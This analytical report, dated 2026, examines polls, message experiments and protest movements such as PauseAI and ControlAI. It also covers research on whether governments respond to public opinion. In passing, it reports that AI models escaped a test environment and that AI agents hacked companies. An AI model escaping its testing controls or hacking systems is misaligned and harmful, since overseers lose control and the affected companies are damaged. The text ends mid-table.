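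Other surveys also put AI well down the list of concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities in October. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. When a British survey asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list, 9% mentioned AI, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 58% climate change.

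Voters can quickly come to care about an issue they had ranked as a low priority. Jain compares AI with abortion in the US. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. If so, campaigners on extinction will find it harder to persuade people, since nobody can experience extinction beforehand, though a serious accident might make the risk seem less theoretical.

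Opinion on AI may influence voting more in Britain. *UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults, describes views on AI as "increasingly shaping how people vote". Even if that influence is growing, it may still decide very few votes.

### Has fear of losing control fallen?

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI safety, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and published the results in 2025. It found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners had talked more about extinction in those years, so some critics see the drop as evidence that warning about extinction doesn't work.

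Most American polls show nothing like that fall. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how many adults feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives who worried about this barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

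These results conflict less than they seem to. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so worries about schoolwork or customer service could keep its figure steady while fear of losing control declined. YouGov compares 2023 with 2026, and concern could have dipped in between and recovered. A yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University gives some evidence of such a dip, as attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened (Gallup, 2026). The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the last year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. If concern did dip, Seismic's second figure would come from near the bottom. That figure also covers a group of countries rather than the US alone.

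Even so, a fall of 31 points in two years is suspiciously large. The biggest change Pew found in any year was 14 points, between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT had just introduced millions of people to the technology. Nothing comparable happened to reassure people about losing control. Differences in the questions or the respondents probably explain part of Seismic's result.

Even if the whole fall were real, it would be weak evidence about the effect of campaigning. Concern may have fallen because people got used to chatbots, and it might have fallen further if nobody had warned them. The 36% figure is also probably out of date, because AI models have since escaped a test environment and hacked a company, and several AI leaders have called for a slowdown.

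Another problem is that all the growth in YouGov's trend came from liberals. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. YouGov uses the kind of volunteer panel that Roser excludes, so the exact levels are somewhat uncertain. But the gap is too wide to dismiss, and AP-NORC found a similar one in a random sample.

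### What experiments have found

Polls can't show what changed anyone's mind. For that, researchers need to assign people at random to different messages and compare their answers afterwards.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

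So even a headline can shift opinion a little, and a campaign about extinction needn't harm campaigns about other AI problems. But the experiments measured only concern, and polls already show that many people are concerned without being very committed.

A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, produced much larger numbers. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short readings about catastrophic risk. Twenty were friends and family, and 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned than before, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that it is highly feasible to change people's minds this way.

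The pilot can't show that the arguments themselves changed people's minds, because every participant read something alarming. Participants also reported their own change of mind, and people asked whether an article affected them often give the answer they think the researcher wants. If half of them would have reported more concern after reading any article about AI, the arguments themselves would account for only 29 of the 79 percentage points. Wilson needed a comparison group that read about something else, and needed to ask people how concerned they were rather than how much they had changed.

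Wilson also described the effect on concern as moderate, citing Cohen's *f* of 0.228. In this kind of test, Cohen's *f* measures how far apart the averages of the four groups were, relative to the spread of answers within each group:

*f* = √(*F* × 3 / 96) = √(1.67 × 3 / 96) ≈ 0.228

*F* is the test's measure of the differences between groups, 3 is the number of groups minus one, and 96 is the number of participants minus the number of groups. The test compares the four readings with one another, so it doesn't measure whether reading any of them had an effect. If all four worked equally well, differences this large would still turn up by chance about 18% of the time. A story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally did worst, but with 25 readers each, this ranking is only an idea to test in a larger study.

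### The British trial of eleven arguments

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a much larger trial in March 2026. It recruited 3,467 British adults, registered its plan in advance and tested which of 11 arguments about the harms of AI would make people willing to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as intentions.

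*The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the Lab's article in Transcend, stresses that job losses ranked well below the environment, even though people mention jobs more than any other concern when unprompted. People will not necessarily act on a worry that comes easily to mind.

The index compares the arguments with each other but doesn't show how large an effect any of them had. A score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the results to its strongest argument. If so, environmental harm would have scored 100 whether it persuaded a tenth of readers or half of them. The petition total doesn't show the size of the effect either, because some people would have signed without reading any of the arguments.

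Smaller gaps in the ranking may also be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each argument had roughly 300 readers. With about a quarter of people signing the petition, two arguments would need to differ by around seven percentage points before we could be fairly confident that one really produced more signatures. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is probably real, but the order in the middle could easily change if the study were repeated.

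The Lab found that anger was the emotion most closely associated with action. Researchers randomized the arguments but not people's anger, and people who get angry about AI may already be the sort who sign petitions. The finding therefore doesn't mean that campaigners should try to make people angry.

Jobs and children were the highest-ranked themes in the Centre for Future Generations' message tests, while the environment ranked highest in the Lab's trial. Extinction ranked last in both, so that finding is more dependable.

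### From survey answers to lasting action

People are also poor judges of what will move them. The London School of Economics' *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field trial its researchers ran with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. People said a gentle, polite message would motivate them, but when the researchers tested messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users, urgent instructions with pictures of local flooding worked better. AI campaigners who use focus groups to choose messages could be misled in the same way.

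An answer given right after reading doesn't show what someone will think next month. In a 2011 study of a Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where a campaign's television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. The effects of conversations may last longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Neither study was about AI, and prejudice is not much like fear of a future technology. Still, they suggest that a billion people who each see one advertisement won't stay persuaded for long, and that creators with regular viewers have an advantage over paid spots.

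Better evidence would be cheap. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding application for message tests in the US and UK, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. The Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign cost about 600 times as much. Groups that spend millions of dollars on a message should spend a few tens of thousands testing whether it works and checking again after three months.

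### Extinction or everyday harms

The experiments are relevant to a long-running dispute about framing. ControlAI wants campaigners to state extinction risk plainly, and Miotti and colleagues call vague dislike of AI "sometimes actively harmful" because it leads to weak laws. They also object to evasiveness, and cite a Senate hearing as an example. A senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his earlier warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and wondered whether he had meant jobs. Altman did not correct him and went on to talk about employment.

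Wilson's conversations with friends and family slightly support ControlAI's view. Some sceptics told him that people always panic about new technology and then nothing happens. Others couldn't see why a machine without desires would turn on anyone. Explaining how a system might pursue a goal too literally often helped with the second group, while citing worried experts convinced only some people. Wilson came to think that people were mostly sceptical because they didn't know the argument. But friends who will discuss AI for months are far more patient than someone scrolling through TikTok, so the same explanations may work less well there.

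Critics think most people struggle to engage with the extinction message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue for leading with nearer harms such as lost jobs. CFG's summary of the paper, which has the same title, lists three psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't easily imagine themselves in a story about human extinction. The Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State co-authored the paper, so it comes from people who run public campaigns as well as study them.

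The threat to jobs is less personal than it sounds, because many Americans expect other people's jobs to go. Nearly eight in ten expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Local harms are more immediate. According to ZNetwork's copy of the Social Change Lab article, Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Their reasons included water, energy, noise and the lack of community consent. But a resident who defeats a data centre may be happy to see it built two counties away, in which case the campaign hasn't slowed AI development.

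Arguments about children may be the most promising of the three. More than two thirds of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, so many parents can picture the danger. Social Change Lab tested harm to relationships in general and got a modest result, but didn't separately test the argument about children and companions. But these arguments would probably lead people to demand an age limit, which companies could accept while continuing to build superintelligence.

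The critics have the better evidence when the audience is broad and the demand is general. A group that wants as many people as possible to sign a petition for AI regulation next month should probably not open with extinction. ControlAI has a good argument about what happens afterwards, but little evidence for it. Neither set of message tests shows whether someone recruited through worries about water or jobs would later support an international ban.

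The averages in these trials may also hide the people a movement needs most. Suppose a thousand people read about jobs, and 300 sign a petition but only one becomes a volunteer. Another thousand read about extinction, and 100 sign but ten volunteer. The jobs message would win the trial, but the extinction message would be much better for PauseAI. This pattern is plausible, because anyone who accepts that AI could kill their family has a strong reason to give up weekends to campaign. But a trial would need many thousands of participants to detect such rare commitment.

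ControlAI's best results also come from a different audience, lawmakers in private briefings. They have time to ask questions, and part of their job is to think about unlikely disasters. ControlAI's success in Parliament is consistent with the public trials, but it doesn't show that the same message would work in a thirty-second advertisement.

A campaign could test the dispute by recruiting some people with messages about extinction and others with messages about jobs, children or data centres. Six months later it would ask all of them to write to their representative in support of a ban on superintelligence, and count the letters from each group.

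## From concern to organised participation

Most people who worry about AI never write to a politician or go to a protest, whatever message worried them. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation, now called the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A treaty on AI would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so each person can leave the work to others.

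On a strictly selfish calculation, going to a march makes sense only if

*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is how much one more marcher raises the chance of success, *B* is what success is worth to that person and *C* is the cost of going. Suppose someone values success at $10 million because it would save their life, and a day's marching costs them $100 in fares and lost time. They should go only if their presence raises the chance of success by more than one in 100,000. Few people in a crowd of a million could believe that theirs does. Someone who cared equally about all 8.3 billion people should go even if their presence raised the chance by only one in 800 trillion.

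People don't work this out before deciding to take part, but it fits how PauseAI's German organisers find local leaders. They do so partly by approaching effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible for strangers. Da Rui and Fournes expect the movement to grow faster once people see it as protecting themselves rather than future generations. That may well make people angrier and more attentive, but people who act out of self-interest also have the most reason to leave the work to others.

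Benjamin Schmidt, who now co-leads PauseAI Germany, first thought about superintelligence as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026). He assumed that it was at least fifty years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that other people would deal with it if somebody did. ChatGPT and a Google DeepMind system for predicting protein structures changed his mind, and he gave up a doctorate to campaign.

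People who want to help often have no obvious task, so campaigners have made it very easy to write to lawmakers. ControlAI's online tool takes seconds, but at the group's usual response rate its current subscribers would send only about 3,600 messages per request. Even if all the subscribers lived in the US, that would be about eight messages for each seat in the House of Representatives. PauseAI's equivalent, Activoice, lets people send a personalised email in under a minute, and each national group chooses which politicians to target. PauseAI's campaign around an AI summit in India in February 2026 produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. Its petition did less well at first, with 1,000 signatures a few days before the summit, according to PauseAI Global's *Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026).

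Fatalism is harder to fix with software. To someone who believes nobody can stop AI development, *p* is zero and no value of *B* justifies the trip. Da Rui and Fournes call this belief self-fulfilling, and they think many people also hide their worry because they expect others to find it odd. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares these people to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but go out of business if they lose it alone. Polls show that many people are concerned about AI, but it is much easier to tell a pollster about it than to tell colleagues.

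### Recruiting through friends

When activism is risky or demanding, having friends involved seems to matter more than strong beliefs. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. About a quarter withdrew before it began. Those who withdrew believed in the cause about as strongly as those who went, but had fewer friends taking part and less experience of activism.

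Damon Centola's *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) argues that people usually need encouragement from several trusted contacts before they take a costly or controversial step. If 1% of a country's people were activists, spread evenly, and everyone had 20 close friends, about 18% of people would have at least one activist friend, but only one in a thousand would have at least three. The same number of activists concentrated in a few towns and workplaces would recruit far more people. A billion viewers scattered around the world are close to the worst case for recruitment, because most would know nobody else involved.

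PauseAI therefore trains organisers who train other organisers, a method the civil rights leader Ella Baker used. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended its conference in Brussels in February 2026, and some of them founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks. Training organisers is much slower than buying advertisements, at least at first, and local groups can collapse when one or two volunteers move away. But a group that survives can go on recruiting after the advertising money has run out.

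### Tilly's signals and Moyer's roles

A movement also has to look strong to politicians who will never attend its meetings. Charles Tilly's four signals describe what they look for:

- **Worthiness:** participants seem respectable, for instance because clergy or parents with children are among them.
- **Unity:** they share a demand, and often banners or slogans.
- **Numbers:** many people march, sign or write.
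- **Commitment:** they accept some cost, such as standing in the rain or risking arrest.

Tilly suggested that the signals multiply, so a movement that completely lacks one of them has no strength. Nobody can measure commitment well enough to calculate a movement's strength this way, but the idea explains why a huge petition can leave politicians unmoved if signing it takes no effort. To look worthy of attention, PauseAI sends experienced volunteers to meet politicians.

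Unity has been more difficult. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI has also publicly broken with PauseAI US, a separate organisation, over attacks on people's character. Critics replying to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought the public needs to be able to judge the character of people who build dangerous technology. The break probably gave PauseAI some worthiness but reduced unity, and two organisations with nearly the same name will continue to confuse people.

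The activist Bill Moyer argued that lasting movements need people in four roles, and that they tend to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. da Rui and Fournes apply his scheme to AI:

| Role | Work | Who does it, according to PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understands the problem and makes concern seem normal | Explainers such as Robert Miles, and scientists such as Hinton and Bengio |
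| Change Agent | Educates and organises citizens | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs officials and drafts policy | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that draw on general hostility to AI |

PauseAI holds protests to show how many people support a pause, so it doesn't consider itself a Rebel in Moyer's scheme. Politicians may not see the difference. Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner for its London march in February 2026, organised another march that December with Extinction Rebellion, which is known for blocking roads. Moyer's scheme can help friendly organisations divide up work, but they can't choose how outsiders will see them.

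### PauseAI's numbers and money

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 from its start in 2023 to mid-2026, while the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign alone cost more than thirteen times as much. By mid-2026, PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. Its French group had over a hundred paying members and its own staff, and its German group had briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament. That is a lot to achieve on this budget, although PauseAI compiled the list of achievements itself while asking for donations.

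PauseAI's protests have grown quickly. Only two people came to the first one in Britain, in 2023. More than 300 joined the London march on 28 February 2026, which PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. A PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). If attendance kept growing at the rate seen between the two 2026 events, it would double about every five months and reach 100,000 in the second half of 2029. However, two events are very thin evidence for a trend, and a burst of publicity in September explains at least part of the growth.

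That publicity gave the movement a trigger event. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article from Social Change Lab, listed a trigger event among five things that movements need, along with grievances, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. AI had not yet had one. In September 2026, news broke of AI agents hacking companies, along with warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days.

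This is good evidence for PauseAI's claim that a movement must be ready before a shock arrives. It also shows how few people who sign up go on to attend a rally. If at least 20,000 people joined in September and all 1,000 people at the November rally were among them, at most one new supporter in twenty attended. Some of the others may have written letters or lived too far away.

PauseAI had expected its money to run out in October 2026. It needed about $300,000 a year to survive, $1 million for its planned expansion, which included new groups in Asia, and $3.5 million to start paid campaigns. *One year of PauseAI UK* said that the global organisation could fund the British group only until the end of June, and PauseAI UK said in an appeal that its reserves would cover about three months of minimal spending.

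The November rally shows that the movement outlived its October deadline, but not whether the funding for PauseAI's executive staff did, because volunteers can hold a rally without a paid team. On 25 November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded and that more money would be useful within weeks, not months. One participant in the debate over PauseAI US said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety work, had stopped funding advocacy altogether. If so, PauseAI's shortage of money reflects donors' policies as well as its own performance.

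### A conditional march and a million signatures

The organisers of a planned march linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are more cautious about small protests. The march in Washington would call for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but they will schedule it only if 100,000 people pledge to come. They argue that large marches can be powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. The condition also reassures supporters that they won't travel across the country to join a tiny crowd.

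By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged to join the *March to Stop Superintelligence* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about 1% of the 100,000 target, and another 1,896 had asked for updates. More employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter than had pledged to march by then. The total may now be much higher, because these figures predate the September surge. The pledge means people won't waste a journey if too few sign up, but it doesn't reduce free-riding, since each supporter can still wait for 100,000 others to pledge. PauseAI's small marches have given its organisers practice and a list of people who will turn up.

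The Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for much less. Signing through Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) requires a name, an email address and a country. The declaration gathered 340,000 names between March and September 2026, the latest available count, and at that pace would reach its target of one million around September 2027. Its institutional backers may impress politicians more than the number of signatures does. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Unions and churches can already reach their members and bring them together, which an email list can't do. But the declaration covers many harms, and a teachers' union that endorses it hasn't promised to campaign for a pause.

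### Humans in Control

Humans in Control has adopted methods from the climate movement. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March, succeeded Vael Gates as its executive director on 10 August 2026. The group uses what organisers call a snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. If ten staff members each trained ten leaders, and each leader recruited ten people, the group would have 100 volunteer leaders and 1,000 team members.

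So far, most of that work has been forming teams and giving talks, and volunteers across the US are due to give presentations on 14 November. Humans in Control says it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay, take on real responsibility and keep their teams going without close supervision. Those are better tests than attendance at a single event. The group hopes that whoever wins the 2028 election will take executive action in early 2029. That schedule is sensible for building an organisation, but worryingly slow if Gates is right that there is little time to slow AI.

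### Turnout over extinction and over data centres

Message tests suggest that environmental harm motivates people more than extinction. If that were also true of turnout, protests about data centres should be larger than those about extinction. The protests of 2026 don't show a clear pattern, partly because many of them combine the two issues.

Some protests focused on the most advanced AI. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) described one outside a technology conference days after the September warnings. *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covered another, where protesters called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

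Other protests were broader. Irreplaceable, which climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights organisations launched in August, held a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partners, including Humans in Control and National Nurses United. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) noted signs about water and data centres at the San Francisco event. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists data centres, copyright and surveillance among its reasons for marching in December, though some of the placards that day also read "Stop AI before it stops us".

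| Date in 2026 | Protest | Main concerns | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | Pause and present harms | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable walkout, San Francisco site | Freeze, data centres | About two dozen | KQED |
| November | Anthropic's stock market debut | Self-improving AI | More than 100 | IBTimes UK |
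| 21 November | PauseAI rally | Pause | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Data centres, state control of AI | Hundreds | Mills |

The walkout took place in 50 cities and campuses. If turnout at every site had matched San Francisco's, about 1,200 people would have taken part. PauseAI's rally drew more people than the December march, even though Extinction Rebellion has far more experience of organising street protests. That is mildly encouraging for people campaigning about extinction, but publicity, weather or overcounting could easily explain the difference.

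Marches are also a poor measure of opposition to data centres, because most of it is local and people express it at council meetings. The research project Data Center Watch had counted 142 groups organising against data centres in 24 American states by March 2025. In Tucson, Arizona, hundreds of residents attended public meetings about a large proposed data centre, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against it.

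A local campaign avoids most of the obstacles to action. Residents know which building they oppose, when the council will vote and who will cast the votes. A hundred of them may well decide the result, so *p* is large, and the meeting is a short drive away, so *C* is small. Campaigners against superintelligence can't offer a vote like that, but they could copy part of the approach by giving each local group a named legislator and a specific bill.

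### The 3.5% rule

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Each campaign aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence for a territory.

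They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full stated goals within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were also much larger on average, because more people are able and willing to join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army.

Chenoweth worked out the 3.5% figure afterwards, for a talk in 2013. Another political scientist, Mark Lichbach, had suggested that no government could survive if 5% of its people mobilised against it. Chenoweth checked this by dividing each campaign's peak number of participants by the country's population, then looking for a level above which every campaign had succeeded. That level was 3.5%, and all the campaigns that passed it were nonviolent. Many other campaigns succeeded with a smaller share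 of the population.

The rule therefore describes past campaigns, few of which ever became that large. Even if twenty campaigns had passed the threshold and all had won, the true failure rate for such campaigns could be as high as 14% without making that record surprising. Causation may also run the other way, since people join a campaign in large numbers when the government already looks likely to fall.

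In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth named two exceptions to the 3.5% rule. An uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 involved more than 6% of the population, and a 1962 revolt in Brunei involved about 4%, but both failed. Chenoweth called the figure a rule of thumb and stressed that organisation, leadership and momentum may matter as much as size. A movement that aims for that figure without building broader support can't count on winning. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, and Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of those begun in the 2010s had succeeded.

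### Twelve million Americans

In the US, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The Washington march's target of 100,000 people is less than a hundredth of that. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 claimed about seven million participants, or 2% of Americans, for a cause that a large political party already supported.

| Measure | People | Share of population |
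|---|---|---|
| Washington march target | 100,000 | 0.03% of the US |
| 3.5% of Americans taking part | 12 million | 3.5% of the US |
| 3.5% of humanity taking part | 290 million | 3.5% of the world |
| One billion people reached | 1 billion | 12% of the world |

A movement with 3.5% of humanity taking part would have about 290 million participants. A billion viewers would be more than three times that number of participants only if watching a video counted as taking part. Otherwise, 29% of them would have to act at the movement's peak to reach 290 million. Under the invented rates used earlier, reaching a billion people would produce two million organised people, about 0.02% of humanity.

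There are also good reasons to doubt that the rule applies to AI regulation at all. The campaigns Chenoweth studied threatened rulers by making their countries ungovernable. When enough people strike or march, soldiers and officials start to refuse orders, partly because their own relatives are in the crowd, and the ruler loses power. But a government can ignore a march about AI and still collect taxes and command its army.

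Regulation also requires a government to do difficult work, not just leave office. Officials must write rules, inspect data centres and keep enforcing the rules after the protests end. For a treaty, they must also persuade other countries, and 12 million marchers in the US have no direct influence over China. So a movement could mobilise more than 3.5% of the population and still not get a treaty.

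A campaign about AI could also succeed with far fewer people. Democratic governments regularly pass laws after pressure from a few thousand organised citizens, or with no protest, because changing a law threatens them much less than losing power. Neither 12 million nor 290 million is therefore a sensible target for the campaign.

The closest equivalent to soldiers refusing orders is probably engineers refusing to train more powerful models. A few thousand specialists at a handful of companies could disrupt AI development more directly than millions of marchers. But most of them would have to give up highly paid work at the same time, and their employers could try to replace them. Their bargaining power will also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

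## How governments respond to public opinion and pressure

Campaigners who win over millions of people and organise some of them still need a government that will act. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion does. Political scientists have measured it for decades, mostly in the US, and still disagree about how much influence ordinary citizens have.

### When Americans change their minds

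Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, looked at what governments did after Americans changed their minds. They collected questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words between 1935 and 1979, and found 357 significant shifts in the answers. They checked whether policy had changed by a year after each shift. Where it had, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and about nine times in ten when opinion had shifted by 20 percentage points or more.

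Chance alone would produce a match half the time, so a match in two thirds of cases is a modest result. Policy matched opinion most often when the shift in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro thought opinion was often a direct cause of policy, but they warned against concluding that American government is consistently responsive. A war or a recession can move voters and politicians in the same direction without either group following the other.

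By that standard, the rise since 2021 in Pew's measure of concern about AI is fairly large and stable. But few voters make AI a top issue, so it isn't yet salient. Pew's question also measures a mood, so a legislator can't tell from it which bill to support.

### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

Three decades later, Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), where he and Gilens argued that earlier researchers had credited the public with influence that belonged to richer people and organised groups. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and a team of assistants checked whether the government had made each change within four years.

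For every question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile. The second group stood in for the economic elite, although its members had household incomes of only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page also counted how many powerful interest groups took each side. They then estimated how much each influence mattered when the other two stayed constant:

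Chance of adoption = constant + 0.03 × average citizens + 0.76 × affluent citizens + 0.56 × interest groups

Gilens and Page measured support for policy changes among average citizens, the affluent and interest groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When they considered average citizens alone, the coefficient was 0.64, so policy did tend to match what those citizens wanted. The coefficient fell almost to zero once the model included the other two groups. The predicted chance of a change being adopted stayed at about 30% whether few or most average citizens wanted it, but rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five.

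Bashir (2015) objected that this method can't reliably separate the influence of the two income groups, because they mostly want the same things. Even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, the correlation between the groups' preferences was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Bashir tested the method on artificial data with the same correlations and a known amount of influence for average citizens. When their true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still gave an estimate of roughly zero in over a fifth of trials.

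Bashir calculated that a true coefficient of 0.41 was about 40% as likely to produce the published result as Gilens and Page's figure of 0.03. The data therefore favour their figure by only about two and a half to one, which is far too weak to show that average citizens have no influence.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took a simpler approach to the same data, looking only at the 185 proposals on which majorities of middle-income people and the rich disagreed. The two majorities agreed on the other 89.6% of proposals.

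| Who wanted the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle, but not the rich | 78 | 20 | 58 |
| The rich, but not the middle | 107 | 40 | 67 |

The rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns similarly found that even where the two groups differed in how strongly they supported a policy, the outcome was about what you would expect if politicians had listened only to the middle class. The policies the middle class liked best were usually the ones the rich liked best too.

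The critics have the stronger argument, but their results are less encouraging for campaigners than they look. More than three quarters of the middle class's wins came from stopping something the rich wanted. When the middle class wanted a change and the rich did not, the change happened only 26% of the time, compared with 37% when the positions were reversed. A pause needs a new law or treaty, so the 26% figure is the relevant one if affluent Americans turn against it.

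The replies do not overturn the finding on interest groups either. With average and affluent opinion evenly split, the predicted chance of adoption was 16% when five powerful groups strongly opposed a change and 47% when they strongly favoured it. Groups oppose change more often than they support it. Among proposals on which at least one group took a side, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

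Gilens and Page found that business groups had nearly twice the influence of groups with a mass membership, such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Individually, the two kinds of group were about equally influential. AI campaigners therefore have good reason to value the teachers' and actors' unions that have endorsed their declarations, provided the unions go on to lobby.

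Of the 1,779 proposed changes, those with 80% public support were adopted about 43% of the time, and those with narrow majority support about 30% of the time. A ban on superintelligence had 64% support in the Future of Life Institute's poll, so a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of adoption would be between 30% and 43%. That estimate should then be lowered, because a ban would need China's agreement and few of the 1,779 proposals did.

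### Majorities that lose in the states

American states offer more cases to compare, because fifty governments face the same questions. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies in areas including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. Because few pollsters survey every state on every issue, they pooled national polls, estimated how opinion varied with people's state, age, race and education, and weighted the results by the make-up of each state's population.

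They found that states with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both findings could be true if, for example, support in ten states ran from 52% to 79% in three-point steps, and each state adopted the policy only when support reached 67%. Every state with the policy would have more support for it than every state without it, but five of the ten states would lack a policy that most of their people wanted.

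Policy matched majority opinion more often in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures, in states with term limits, and on more salient issues. Interest groups had more effect on whether mismatches leaned left or right than on how many there were.

| Study | What it compared with majority opinion | Match |
|---|---|---|
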